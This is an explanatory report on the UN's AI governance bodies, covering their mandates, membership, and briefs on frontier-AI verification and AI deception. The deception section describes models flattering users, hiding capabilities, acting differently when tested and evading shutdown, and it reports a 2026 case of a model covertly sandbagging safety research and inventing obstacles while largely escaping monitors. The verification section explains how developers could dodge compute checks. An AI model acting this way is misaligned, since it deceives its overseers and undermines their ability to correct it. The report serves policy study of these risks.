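# The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board and the other UN bodies on AI governance

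## Four UN bodies and one agreement on AI, and whom each answers to

Between 2023 and 2025 the United Nations (UN) set up four bodies that deal with the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the rules, institutions and agreements that governments and others use to try to steer the technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres created the Scientific Advisory Board (the Board) in August 2023 and the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) that October. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue). It had committed to both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), an agreement among the UN's member states on digital technology.

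The names are easy to mix up, and the quickest way to tell the bodies apart is by who created them. The Secretary-General, who runs the UN's staff, can appoint advisers on his own authority. He need not follow their advice, and governments have no vote on what they write. The General Assembly consists of all 193 member states, with one vote each, and a body it creates works for those states on terms they have agreed. The Secretary-General created the Board and the Advisory Body, which advise him. The Assembly created the Panel, which assesses the science for every government, and the Dialogue, where governments and others meet to talk.

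### The Scientific Advisory Board

Guterres announced the Board on 3 August 2023 to advise UN leaders on breakthroughs in science and technology (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio appointed Member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board*, 2023). AI is one of many subjects it covers. As of March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications* page listed eleven science briefs, short papers that sum up current knowledge of a scientific subject for policymakers. Two of them are about AI, one on verification (ways to check a party's claims about how it builds or uses AI) and one on deception by AI systems. The other nine cover subjects ranging from deep-sea mining to small nuclear reactors.

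An earlier scientific advisory board served the UN from 2014 to 2016. The United Nations' *Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme* (2025), the project document for the present Board's staff and funding, describes what went wrong with the earlier one. The earlier board's secretariat was in Paris, cut off from daily decisions in New York. Its 26 members could reach the UN's leaders only through one report and one retreat a year, and they had no wider circle of experts to call on. The present Board's secretariat is inside the Secretary-General's executive office, in the team that supports senior decisions.

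Under its terms of reference (United Nations, 2025), the Board gives the Secretary-General and his senior managers rapid advice on emerging issues. Two members serve as co-chairs for a year at a time and agree the Board's priorities with the Secretary-General. Members meet in person at least once a year. They receive travel costs but no pay, must declare conflicts of interest, and are expected to keep the Board's discussions and documents confidential.

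In early 2025 the Board had 14 members, half of them independent scientists and half senior UN officials. A leaflet from the UN Scientific Advisory Board names the independent seven:

- Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li, both AI researchers
- the marine scientist Asha de Vos
- the ecologist Sandra Díaz
- the physicist and writer Alan Lightman
- the neuroscientist Thomas Südhof
- the lawyer Thuli Madonsela

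The seven UN seats are tied to particular jobs. Five go to the chief scientists of the UN bodies for the environment, food, health, weather, and education and science. The other two go to the Secretary-General's technology envoy and the rector of the United Nations University, the UN's research institution. All members nominally act in a personal capacity, which is a little odd for those who hold their seats because of their UN posts.

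The Board's current membership is less clear. The United Nations' *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), which covers the Board's work in 2025, gives 15 members in its summary (eight external, seven from the UN) but 14 in its list of outputs. At least two outside scientists have joined since the leaflet appeared. HEJNU's *African scientific leadership gains global voice* (March 2026) reports the appointment of Abdoulaye Djimdé, a malaria researcher from Mali. Caltech's *Anima Anandkumar Appointed to UN Scientific Advisory Board* reports that Anandkumar, an AI researcher, joined a 15-person board. With these two and the original seven, there should be nine outside scientists and seven UN officials, or 16 members in total, unless somebody has left or a seat is empty.

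In May 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Board Members* page listed nine people: the original seven outsiders and two UN officials. It did not list Djimdé or Anandkumar, but it is probably incomplete. The UN seats also change hands as people change jobs. Véronique Bouchet has taken over from Ko Barrett for the World Meteorological Organization. The UN Environment Programme's chief scientist also has a seat on the Board, and the new one, Åsa Persson, starts on 12 October 2026, according to the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change's *Åsa Persson steps down from the European Scientific Advisory Board*.

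The Board also has a network of 11 scientific institutions, including the International Science Council, the Global Young Academy and the Organization for Women in Science for the Developing World. According to the Board's leaflet, these institutions represent more than 100,000 working scientists; the UN MPTF Office, which administers the programme's funds, puts the figure at over 200,000. Far fewer people contribute to any one brief, as the programme's target is to consult an average of four experts for each product.

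### How a brief comes about

The Board's members choose the subjects of its briefs on the advice of the Secretary-General, and other UN leaders can also request one. At a retreat in New York on 11 and 12 September 2025, the members worked on topics for the next round and talked with Guterres, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Annual Retreat of the Scientific Advisory Board*. Researchers at the United Nations University then gather the evidence and write the draft. *Supporting the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board* (United Nations University, 2025) describes this as the university's main role. For several briefs, the researchers drew on units in Brazil, Colombia and Uganda that specialise in summarising existing studies. Board members, network institutions and outside specialists comment on the text.

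So the Board's eminent members mostly choose and review the work, and the university's staff do most of the writing. This is common for advisory boards, but it affects how much weight the membership list deserves.

Under the United Nations project document, the Secretary-General's office reviews each brief for risk before it goes on the website, and a steering committee approves all reports before publication, to limit harm to the UN's reputation. The committee consists of officials from the Secretary-General's office, the university and the UN's project-services agency, and the Secretary-General's office nominates its chair. The Board calls its insights independent, and perhaps they are. Nothing in the document suggests that the committee has ever changed a finding. But UN officials control what appears under the Board's name, and a government that distrusts the UN leadership has some reason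 to take that into account.

Some of the Board's advice is never published. In 2025 the Board gave Guterres a dedicated briefing on neurotechnology and synthetic biology. It also took part in an annual "horizon scan", a survey of coming scientific developments that the secretariat presented to the UN's senior managers in April and circulated internally.

It is unclear how much any of this changes decisions. The project document set a target for the UN's top management committees to make five decisions a year that reflect options informed by the Board. The UN progress report for 2025 lists nine finished briefs, as well as meetings, translations and contacts with country offices, but gives no figure for such decisions.

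### The four bodies side by side

Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), established both the Panel and the Dialogue. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), and Guterres's remarks at the body's launch describe its purpose and working rules. In the table, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" work means work that gives evidence relevant to policy choices without saying which choice to make.

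| Body | Who appoints or convenes it | Whom it serves | May UN staff sit on it? | May it recommend policy? | Is military AI in scope? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Board | The Secretary-General | The Secretary-General and senior UN officials | Yes: seven seats go with UN posts | Yes | Its terms do not exclude it | No end date in its terms; the supporting programme runs to 31 December 2027 |
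| The Advisory Body | The Secretary-General | The Secretary-General, and governments preparing the Compact | Guterres announced no bar at the launch | Yes, this was its main task | Not excluded: its report raises autonomous weapons | Temporary: formed October 2023, final report September 2024 |
| The Panel | The General Assembly appoints 40 experts from a list that the Secretary-General recommends | All member states | No | No: policy-relevant but non-prescriptive | No | Members serve three years; the Assembly may decide on the Panel's continuation at its 82nd session |
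| The Dialogue | The General Assembly; its President appoints two co-chairs for each meeting | Governments and other participants | It has no fixed membership | It discusses policy; the co-chairs write a summary | No | Yearly; the Assembly may decide on its continuation at the same session |

The Compact contains the decision to set up the Panel and start the Dialogue, which are listed in the last two rows. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024.

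The military column shows that the bodies differ in whether they can address military uses of AI. The Board's brief on verification deals with the danger of an AI arms race between states. The opening lines of the Assembly's resolution limit the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain.

The Panel's first members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Governments could rewrite the Panel's terms, or end it, at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, more than a year before those members finish.

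### Shared members and formal links

When Guterres launched the Advisory Body in October 2023, he told reporters that it would consult "my Scientific Advisory Board", particularly on using AI to speed up advances for the good of all. The United Nations' *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body* records the statement, and IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, also reported it at the time.

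The first recommendation in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, is to create an international scientific panel on AI. The executive summary cites the UN's climate and radiation panels as precedents, proposes two UN agencies as sources of support, and names the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development as a partner. It does not mention the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which already existed and had two leading AI researchers as members. The two groups may well have talked, but the Advisory Body did not present its proposed panel as growing out of the Board's work or needing to fit around it.

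Resolution 79/325 does not mention the Board either. The Panel may informally consult outside experts, which would include Board members, but no rule requires either body to read the other's work, respond to it or coordinate with it. The Board's 2025 workplan included "support for international scientific panels" but did not name any. The progress report for that year lists no work for the AI Panel, but the Assembly created the Panel only in late August, which left little time for any.

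The strongest tie between the Board and the Panel is Bengio, who has sat on the Board since 2023 and also co-chairs the Panel. The resolution bars employees of the UN system from the Panel, but Bengio is an unpaid outside member of the Board, not an employee. He owes the Board confidentiality and owes the Panel continuing disclosure of any interest that might affect his impartiality. The resolution leaves open whether advising the Secretary-General is such an interest.

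Amandeep Gill sat on the Board because he was the Secretary-General's technology envoy, a UN job that would have disqualified him from the Panel.

Guterres also connects the two. He chooses the Board, and he was responsible for running the open call for the Panel's members, recommending the list of 40 to the Assembly, and finding secretariat support for the Panel and the Dialogue from the UN's existing resources.

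The Board does not report to governments, but diplomats in Geneva may still learn less formally what is in its briefs on AI. The United Nations University and a Geneva partner hold invitation-only briefings for diplomats that build on the Board's briefs. The university's *Trusted Spaces for Science, Technology and Diplomacy* (2025) lists two briefings on AI in June 2026, one on deceptive capabilities and one on verification.

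### The Board after Guterres

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the UN has not yet chosen a successor. The Security Council, which has to recommend a candidate, had held ten secret straw polls by 4 December without agreeing on one, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Some diplomats speculate that a senior UN official could act as caretaker if no one is chosen by the end of the year.

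Neither the Board's terms of reference nor its latest progress report covers what happens to it then. The terms have no end date, but a new Secretary-General doesn't have to keep a predecessor's advisers. In 2017, Guterres's office disbanded the board he had inherited, after almost a year of uncertainty, as Research Professional News' *UN science board axed* (2017) reported. His spokesman said Guterres would look into a new panel reflecting his own priorities. The replacement came about six years later.

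The present Board has a few advantages. It gained new members in 2026, its secretariat is already in the right building, and its supporting programme runs for another year after Guterres leaves. The programme has an approved budget of $2.14 million but depends on donors, chiefly an Italian foundation and Quebec's research fund. The United Nations progress report lists securing funding as one of the year's main difficulties.

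At a debate in Geneva on 9 June 2026, Robbert Dijkgraaf, the incoming president of the International Science Council, asked the candidates for Secretary-General how they would strengthen the role of science in the UN (Chikumbi, 2026, *The next U.N. leader may need to be a science diplomat*). The next Secretary-General could keep the Board, rebuild it or let it lapse without asking the member states. The Panel is safer from a change of Secretary-General because only the General Assembly can decide whether it continues.

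## What the Scientific Advisory Board has advised on AI

The Board has published two science briefs on AI, *Verification of Frontier AI* on 13 June 2025 and *AI Deception* on 19 March 2026. It had not published a third by the end of August 2026, when the newest brief on the UN Scientific Advisory Board's list was about tipping points in the climate and other Earth systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, not the Board, published a brief on losing control of AI agents in September (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

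The UN Scientific Advisory Board's yearly survey of coming developments, *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), also covers AI and draws on 192 scientists and technologists. Its main message about AI is that governments, health services and researchers are building it into systems they depend on, while regulation lags behind. This advice is so general that it is hard to act on, and the two briefs go further.

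### What the Board means by verification

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* begins with the danger of an arms race. Major powers increasingly treat frontier AI (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones) as a national security priority, and none of them can easily tell what the others are building. Verification could reduce this uncertainty without exposing anyone's secrets. States might check claims about the amount of computing power used for a model, the location of the chips, the training data, or the results of safety tests.

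Nobody can yet check a model by looking inside it. The Board considers current methods for understanding a model's inner workings too weak to prove anything to an outsider, so it turns to what surrounds the model. It names four ways of checking:

- audits by people, which need some access and trust
- software records that are difficult to falsify, possibly with the help of cryptography
- hardware that can attest to what a developer did
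- legal protection for whistleblowers, so that employees can confirm or contradict their employer's claims

Most of the brief is about computing power, or compute. The Board gives five reasons, of unequal strength, for checking AI through the chips that run it.

### Five premises about compute

The compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so a developer can't reach the frontier without a great many chips. But better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given level of ability, so a compute limit that covers every dangerous model today may miss some in a few years. The *Summary* from MIRI, a research institute that wants states to be able to halt AI development, lists this among the core problems for verification.

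Compute is *detectable* because large-scale training needs large data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), satellites reliably pick out sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because such sites have far more cooling equipment than other buildings of their size. At 1,000 chips the cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

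Small hidden sites matter more when the limit on training runs is lower. An H100 chip can realistically sustain 400 trillion operations a second in training. At that rate, a hidden site with 1,000 of them would take about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run that the Board gives as an example of what to report. That's not much of a threat, but the strictest treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and the same site could perform that many in a month. Small sites can also pool their work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have used ordinary internet connections to train models across chips on different continents. These models had up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by frontier standards.

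Unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy, compute is *excludable*, meaning that suppliers can withhold it. The Board itself points out, however, that people smuggle chips and that a developer can rent a data centre in another country. It is unclear how many chips have been smuggled. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. An unknown owner is not evidence of smuggling, but some of these chips could be in hidden facilities. Renting is harder to deal with, since the chips never cross a border. Exclusion works well only if the countries with spare data centres take part, and some of them may object to a system that lets others cut them off.

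Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the links between chips. But governments still rely on figures that developers report, and Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical way of checking them. The H100 chip has built-in counters, but they are meant for debugging and can be tampered with. Even an accurate count is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer can stay under a limit on training compute by fine-tuning an existing model, training a small model to imitate a larger one, or using more compute when the model runs.

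Compute is also *concentrated*. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, and only a few companies have enough of them to build frontier models. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three firms make the special memory these chips need and that one, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Concentration is probably the strongest of the five premises, though it helps mainly with chips that nobody has made yet. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, but Ansari thinks the window for relying on its concentration is already narrowing.

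### How a reporting scheme would work

Under one scheme that the Board describes as promising and technically feasible, developers would report large training runs in advance, and the companies that supply the compute would check that they had.

Say a developer wants 30,000 H100s for 100 days. At the rate assumed above, that is just over 10^26 operations, so the developer has to notify its government or a designated international body. It then orders the chips from a cloud company, which checks that the notice exists and matches the order before providing them, and refuses if there is no notice. A university group that wants 500 chips for a week doesn't have to report anything.

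Governments would learn who was training large models and where. They could then require licences and reserve large amounts of compute for certified developers from participating countries. The Board compares cloud companies in this role to airlines checking passenger lists or banks checking identities.

A developer could get around this check fairly easily. It could split its order between two cloud companies, so that each saw a run of half the size and neither asked for a notice. The companies would have to compare records to catch it. A developer that trains models in its own data centres, as Google does, doesn't need a cloud company. The check also confirms only that the developer filed a notice, not that the notice was true.

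Politics may be a bigger obstacle, but the Board does not address it in the brief. A US executive order of October 2023 introduced a reporting rule for large training runs. Another order revoked it in January 2025, five months before the brief came out.

### Checking without seeing secrets

A government may refuse inspection because even the location or size of a data centre reveals sensitive information. The Board suggests four technical ways to reduce this problem.

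*Confidential computing*, a feature of the newest chips, runs a program in a sealed area. To test a model this way, a developer and an evaluator first agree on test code that both have read. The developer then supplies its model, the evaluator supplies its test questions, and each sees only the final result. The Board warns that this protection is unlikely to withstand every state's capabilities. According to Ansari, current versions on AI chips also can't cover a job that runs on many chips at once, such as frontier training.

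*Retrofitted meters*, added to existing equipment, would record how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. The meters would also show whether anyone had tampered with them. They could reveal that a supposedly idle data centre was busy, or perhaps that its activity looked like training, but not what the model was learning.

*New chip designs* could have the checks built in. In principle, such a chip could prove almost anything about a computation while keeping the rest secret, and could even block forbidden computations. But Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that outsiders can't check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival state would have trouble proving that the chip contained no hidden functions.

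*Neutral data centres* would be sites that rival states build and guard together. Harack and colleagues describe how one could work. While a model is training, the developer's equipment produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that can later be used to verify the data but don't reveal it. The developer later brings the data to the neutral site, where the codes show that it is the same data and the other side runs its own secret tests on it. Only the test results leave the site.

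### How soon could states use it?

Experts disagree widely about whether hardware checks that work between states are feasible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. The Board's brief doesn't give the number of experts at each end or their reasons, so "impossible" could mean that the chips can't be made secure or that rivals will never trust them.

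Research from 2025 and 2026 narrows the range a little. Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across scattered data centres. They still concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort. They thought equipment outside the chip might take only months to design and deploy, while a new on-chip mechanism would need several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

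In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out six largely separate layers of checking: one inside the chips, two that use devices attached to them, and three that rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence). They expect that cheats could get around the first three until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes are the closest to ready, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

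These two reports do not independently confirm the brief, because Harack, Trager, Baker and Miles Brundage, a co-author of both reports, all took part in the expert roundtable behind it, and the brief cites a draft of the Harack report. Ansari, who was not at the roundtable, is more pessimistic. Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Ansari estimates that metering inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If that's right, the two-year estimate is far too short for new chips, though it might be long enough for retrofitted meters.

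The Board's emphasis looks slightly off in light of this work. It lists audits and whistleblower protection among its four methods but spends most of the brief on hardware, which is less ready for use. According to MIRI, inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost immediately if states let them in. The Board accepts that a system would have to begin with something simpler than new chips, but it suggests self-reporting and cryptographic records rather than inspections.

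The brief also offers little on undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding them the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. Even excellent meters in every known data centre would not detect forbidden training elsewhere.

### AI deception

The second brief, *AI Deception*, addresses a different obstacle to oversight, that an AI system may mislead the people checking it. The United Nations University's summary of the brief defines deception as an AI system misleading people or other systems about what it knows, intends or can do.

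The Board distinguishes deception from ordinary error. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date has made a mistake, while one that learned the right date but gives a wrong one so that its testers will underrate it is deceiving them. Many cases are less clear. In March 2026 the Board's publications page described deception as behaviour that shapes others' beliefs in misleading ways, and a later version of the list added "intentionally" before "shapes". Honest mistakes can also give people false beliefs, so it is difficult to tell error from deception without some notion of intent. But using intent means that somebody has to decide what counts as an AI system's intention.

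The Board describes several forms of deception by AI models. A model may flatter users even when its own information shows they are wrong, hide what it can do, or conceal its reasoning. It may behave well only while people are evaluating it, or mislead people and other AI systems as part of a strategy. Researchers have seen such behaviour in specialised and general-purpose systems.

A model can become dishonest without anyone intending it. Developers train models by rewarding answers that people or programs rate highly, and if those raters prefer agreeable answers to true ones, the model learns to flatter. Deception may also help a system succeed at its task, as bluffing does in a game. Hiding its behaviour can help a system avoid correction or shutdown. Some models also learn deceptive patterns from their training data.

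The summary lists three ways to detect deception, and the Board finds none of them sufficient alone. Analysing a model's text works only if the text reveals the deception, and the text may omit the model's real reasoning. Black-box testing, which examines a model's behaviour without looking inside it, can miss deception if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Internal inspection would avoid both problems, but it depends on immature methods that the Board judged inadequate in its verification brief.

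Preventing deception has similar limits. Developers can improve the incentives in training, use methods that favour truthful answers, and restrict what a system can access and how much it may do on its own. But systems may adapt. If training punishes the lies that developers catch, a model may learn either to stop lying or to lie in ways they don't catch. The Board therefore wants regulation, monitoring and safer design to advance together. It also calls for shared standards for evaluating models, closer international cooperation, and action before more deceptive systems are in wide use.

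This also makes verification harder. The Board hopes that states will be able to check test results, among other claims. Confidential computing or a neutral data centre could be used to prove that a developer ran the agreed test on the agreed model and reported the true score, but not that the score reflected the model's full ability.

### A case from November 2026

Less than eight months after the deception brief, a case at OpenAI gave a fairly good test of the brief's warning. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", OpenAI (November 2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model was doing worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as capabilities research and about 10% when OpenAI framed it as safety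 research.

This fits the Board's definition, because inventing an obstacle misleads people about what the model can do. It also supports the warning about detection, since OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Comparing the model's results under the two framings, a kind of black-box test, did reveal a gap. The method is therefore useful, but an average over many tasks doesn't show which ones the model held back on.

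The cause matches the Board's summary less closely. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, which is roughly where the Board would look for a cause. But OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and it linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, which the summary does not list among its causes. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors, but the model did worse work without saying so.

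OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. This is consistent with the Board's prediction that deception grows with capability, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

### The briefs' standing and influence

Neither brief is UN policy, and no government has to respond to the verification brief. According to its disclaimer, the verification brief gives the Board's independent assessment, which the UN, the Board's network institutions and the wider scientific community don't necessarily share.

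The clearest documented use is in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The report cites the verification brief in describing what verification could cover, then calls verification essential for turning voluntary principles into coordinated action. The citation doesn't commit any state to anything.

The Board's staff have also promoted the briefs. In 2025 they sent nine, on various subjects, to the UN's resident coordinators, who lead its work in individual countries. The summary of the United Nations progress report mentions published translations of only the synthetic biology and neurotechnology briefs, but the report's results table lists every brief as available in all six official languages. In May 2026 the Board devoted the first episode of its podcast to deceptive AI, with Bengio and the AI policy expert Charlotte Stix as guests.

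There is no evidence that any of this changed a decision. The United Nations progress report says that UN leaders and country officials used the Board's work when making policy, but it gives no example involving AI.

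## How governments acted on the 2024 report Governing AI for Humanity

Unlike the Board, the Advisory Body wrote partly for governments, and it asked them to create new institutions. Two years later, governments have set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting, much as it recommended. They have moved more slowly on the proposals that need money or common rules.

Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in a 2020 plan for digital cooperation, and formed it three years later. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Their interim report of December 2023 set out principles for governing AI, among them that governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. It also described the functions that international institutions might need to perform.

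The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI says it consulted more than 500 experts in 18 "deep dives" on particular issues and received over 250 written submissions. The final report reflects a majority consensus, so the body's members do not necessarily agree with all of it.

### Why the UN?

The Advisory Body called the need for global governance "irrefutable", which is too strong, because its case has three premises and each is open to a reasonable objection.

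The report argued first that AI crosses borders. Developers use minerals and training data from around the world, people in many countries use the same models, and the harms can spread just as widely. But frontier development is far more concentrated than use. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the Panel's estimate that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. For the most powerful models, an agreement between those two governments might achieve more than one among the other 191 UN member states.

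The second premise is that existing governance is patchy. Governments, companies and international bodies had adopted hundreds of guides and sets of principles, mostly voluntary. By mid-2024 the main international standards bodies had issued 117 standards on AI but had not agreed on definitions of basic terms such as fairness and safety. But some of this variety is deliberate. Countries want different things from AI, and one country can correct a bad rule faster than 193 countries together can. A new UN forum may also just add to the fragmentation.

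The Advisory Body's third premise was that most countries have no say in AI governance. As evidence, it looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries, all of them rich, were party to every one, while 118 countries were party to none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group.

The choice of initiatives exaggerates the gap. One was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the count left out regional agreements and UN agreements such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Still, the sample included the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, the main international statements on frontier AI at the time. Most countries had joined neither, so a weaker form of the premise holds.

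The Advisory Body concluded that the UN should provide a common account of the science, a place to discuss policy, help for countries with little AI capacity, and a small office to coordinate this work.

### Why not an agency?

The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one. Its members were unsure whether the hopeful or the frightening forecasts about AI were closer to the truth, and they knew that large international institutions are hard to build. They preferred a network of small bodies that could start quickly.

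*Governing AI for Humanity* says that if the risks became more acute, the world might need an institution with powers to monitor AI, verify compliance, enforce rules and respond to emergencies. The executive summary does not say how acute the risks would have to be. Some people think it is time to start working towards such an institution. According to *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, called for a path towards an AI agency at a side event in Geneva in July 2026.

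### What became of the seven recommendations

The General Assembly adopted the Compact in the same month that the final report came out, so governments had little time to consider the report's exact wording. In the Compact, which is a political commitment and not a treaty, they decided to create the Panel and to "initiate a Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance". They also committed to closing the AI divide (the gap between countries that can build, use and govern AI and those that can't) and to exploring voluntary ways to fund this work.

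| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body wanted | What governments and the UN did | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A yearly report, quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports on new risks | The Assembly created the Panel, with a yearly report and thematic briefs when the Panel thinks them necessary | Adopted with changes |
| Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year, where states could also share serious AI incidents | The Assembly created the Dialogue, with one meeting a year and no specific role in sharing incidents | Adopted with changes |
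| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards, and a forum to find gaps | The Compact calls on standards bodies to work together | Left to voluntary action |
| Capacity network | UN-affiliated centres that share expertise, compute and training data | More than 20 states had nominated centres to a UN-supported network by July 2026 | Altered, and voluntary |
| Global fund | An independently run fund with public and private contributions | In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon send the Assembly his recommendations | Undecided as of July 2026 |
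| Data framework | Common principles and standards for AI training data | The Compact asks a UN commission to set up a working group on data governance in general | Altered |
| UN AI office | A small office that reports to the Secretary-General and supports all the other proposals | The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies does part of this work, alongside ITU and UNESCO | Altered |

The capacity network has made the most progress of the five proposals that did not get their own Assembly body. Senegal spoke for it in Geneva and named centres in China, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The centres have agreed on a framework for cooperation. One of the network's organisers stressed that it connects existing centres rather than creating a new institution. This keeps its costs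 low but limits the network to what its members choose to share.

The fund is harder to set up because somebody has to pay for it. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in developing countries' AI capacity was negligible by comparison (transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*). Pakistan and Zimbabwe spoke in favor of the fund. The financing options under discussion are voluntary, so no large donor has to contribute.

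The Advisory Body wanted the AI office to be the "glue" between the UN's many projects. There is still plenty for such an office to do. A UNESCO official told the meeting that UN bodies were running 623 AI initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one body. The UN has listed these projects in a searchable online hub, which should help countries find them but can't make agencies merge their programmes.

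### The rules of the Dialogue

Resolution 79/325 gives the Dialogue a general purpose, helping AI to serve sustainable development and close digital divides, and seven more specific subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including skills and high-performance computing in developing countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI
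- ways to make different countries' approaches to governance compatible
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. Ministers and other officials speak, the Panel presents its yearly report, and governments discuss themes with companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

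The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary, so governments don't have to negotiate a final text and a single objection can't leave the meeting without a result. This also means the summary is not binding.

The second meeting's co-chairs must also consult governments and try to get them to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, which is the closest the process comes to a negotiation.

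### Geneva, July 2026

The first full meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. The higher participant figure probably counts registrations, because co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia gave the same number for people who had registered.

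Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The same split ran through the two days of the meeting. The governments' choice isn't very surprising, since most UN members are developing countries, and many of their ministers worry more about missing out on AI than about the harm a frontier model might do.

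The format of the governmental session left little room for argument. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a sequenced roadmap for turning priorities into practical steps. Much of the session instead consisted of prepared statements. Most countries had three minutes, and the microphone switched off automatically. The American speaker seems to have run out of time halfway through an invitation to other countries.

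In his opening speech, Guterres asked for more than the Dialogue could deliver, including common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can access, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human help.

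Afterwards the co-chairs identified four areas of emerging convergence, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do a lot for development, but its opportunities need weighing against its risks, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Large gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
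- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These are the co-chairs' observations, and no government has signed them. The first three are broad enough that few would object to them. None of the four mentions testing frontier models, though Guterres had asked for common testing methods.

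### What the main players wanted

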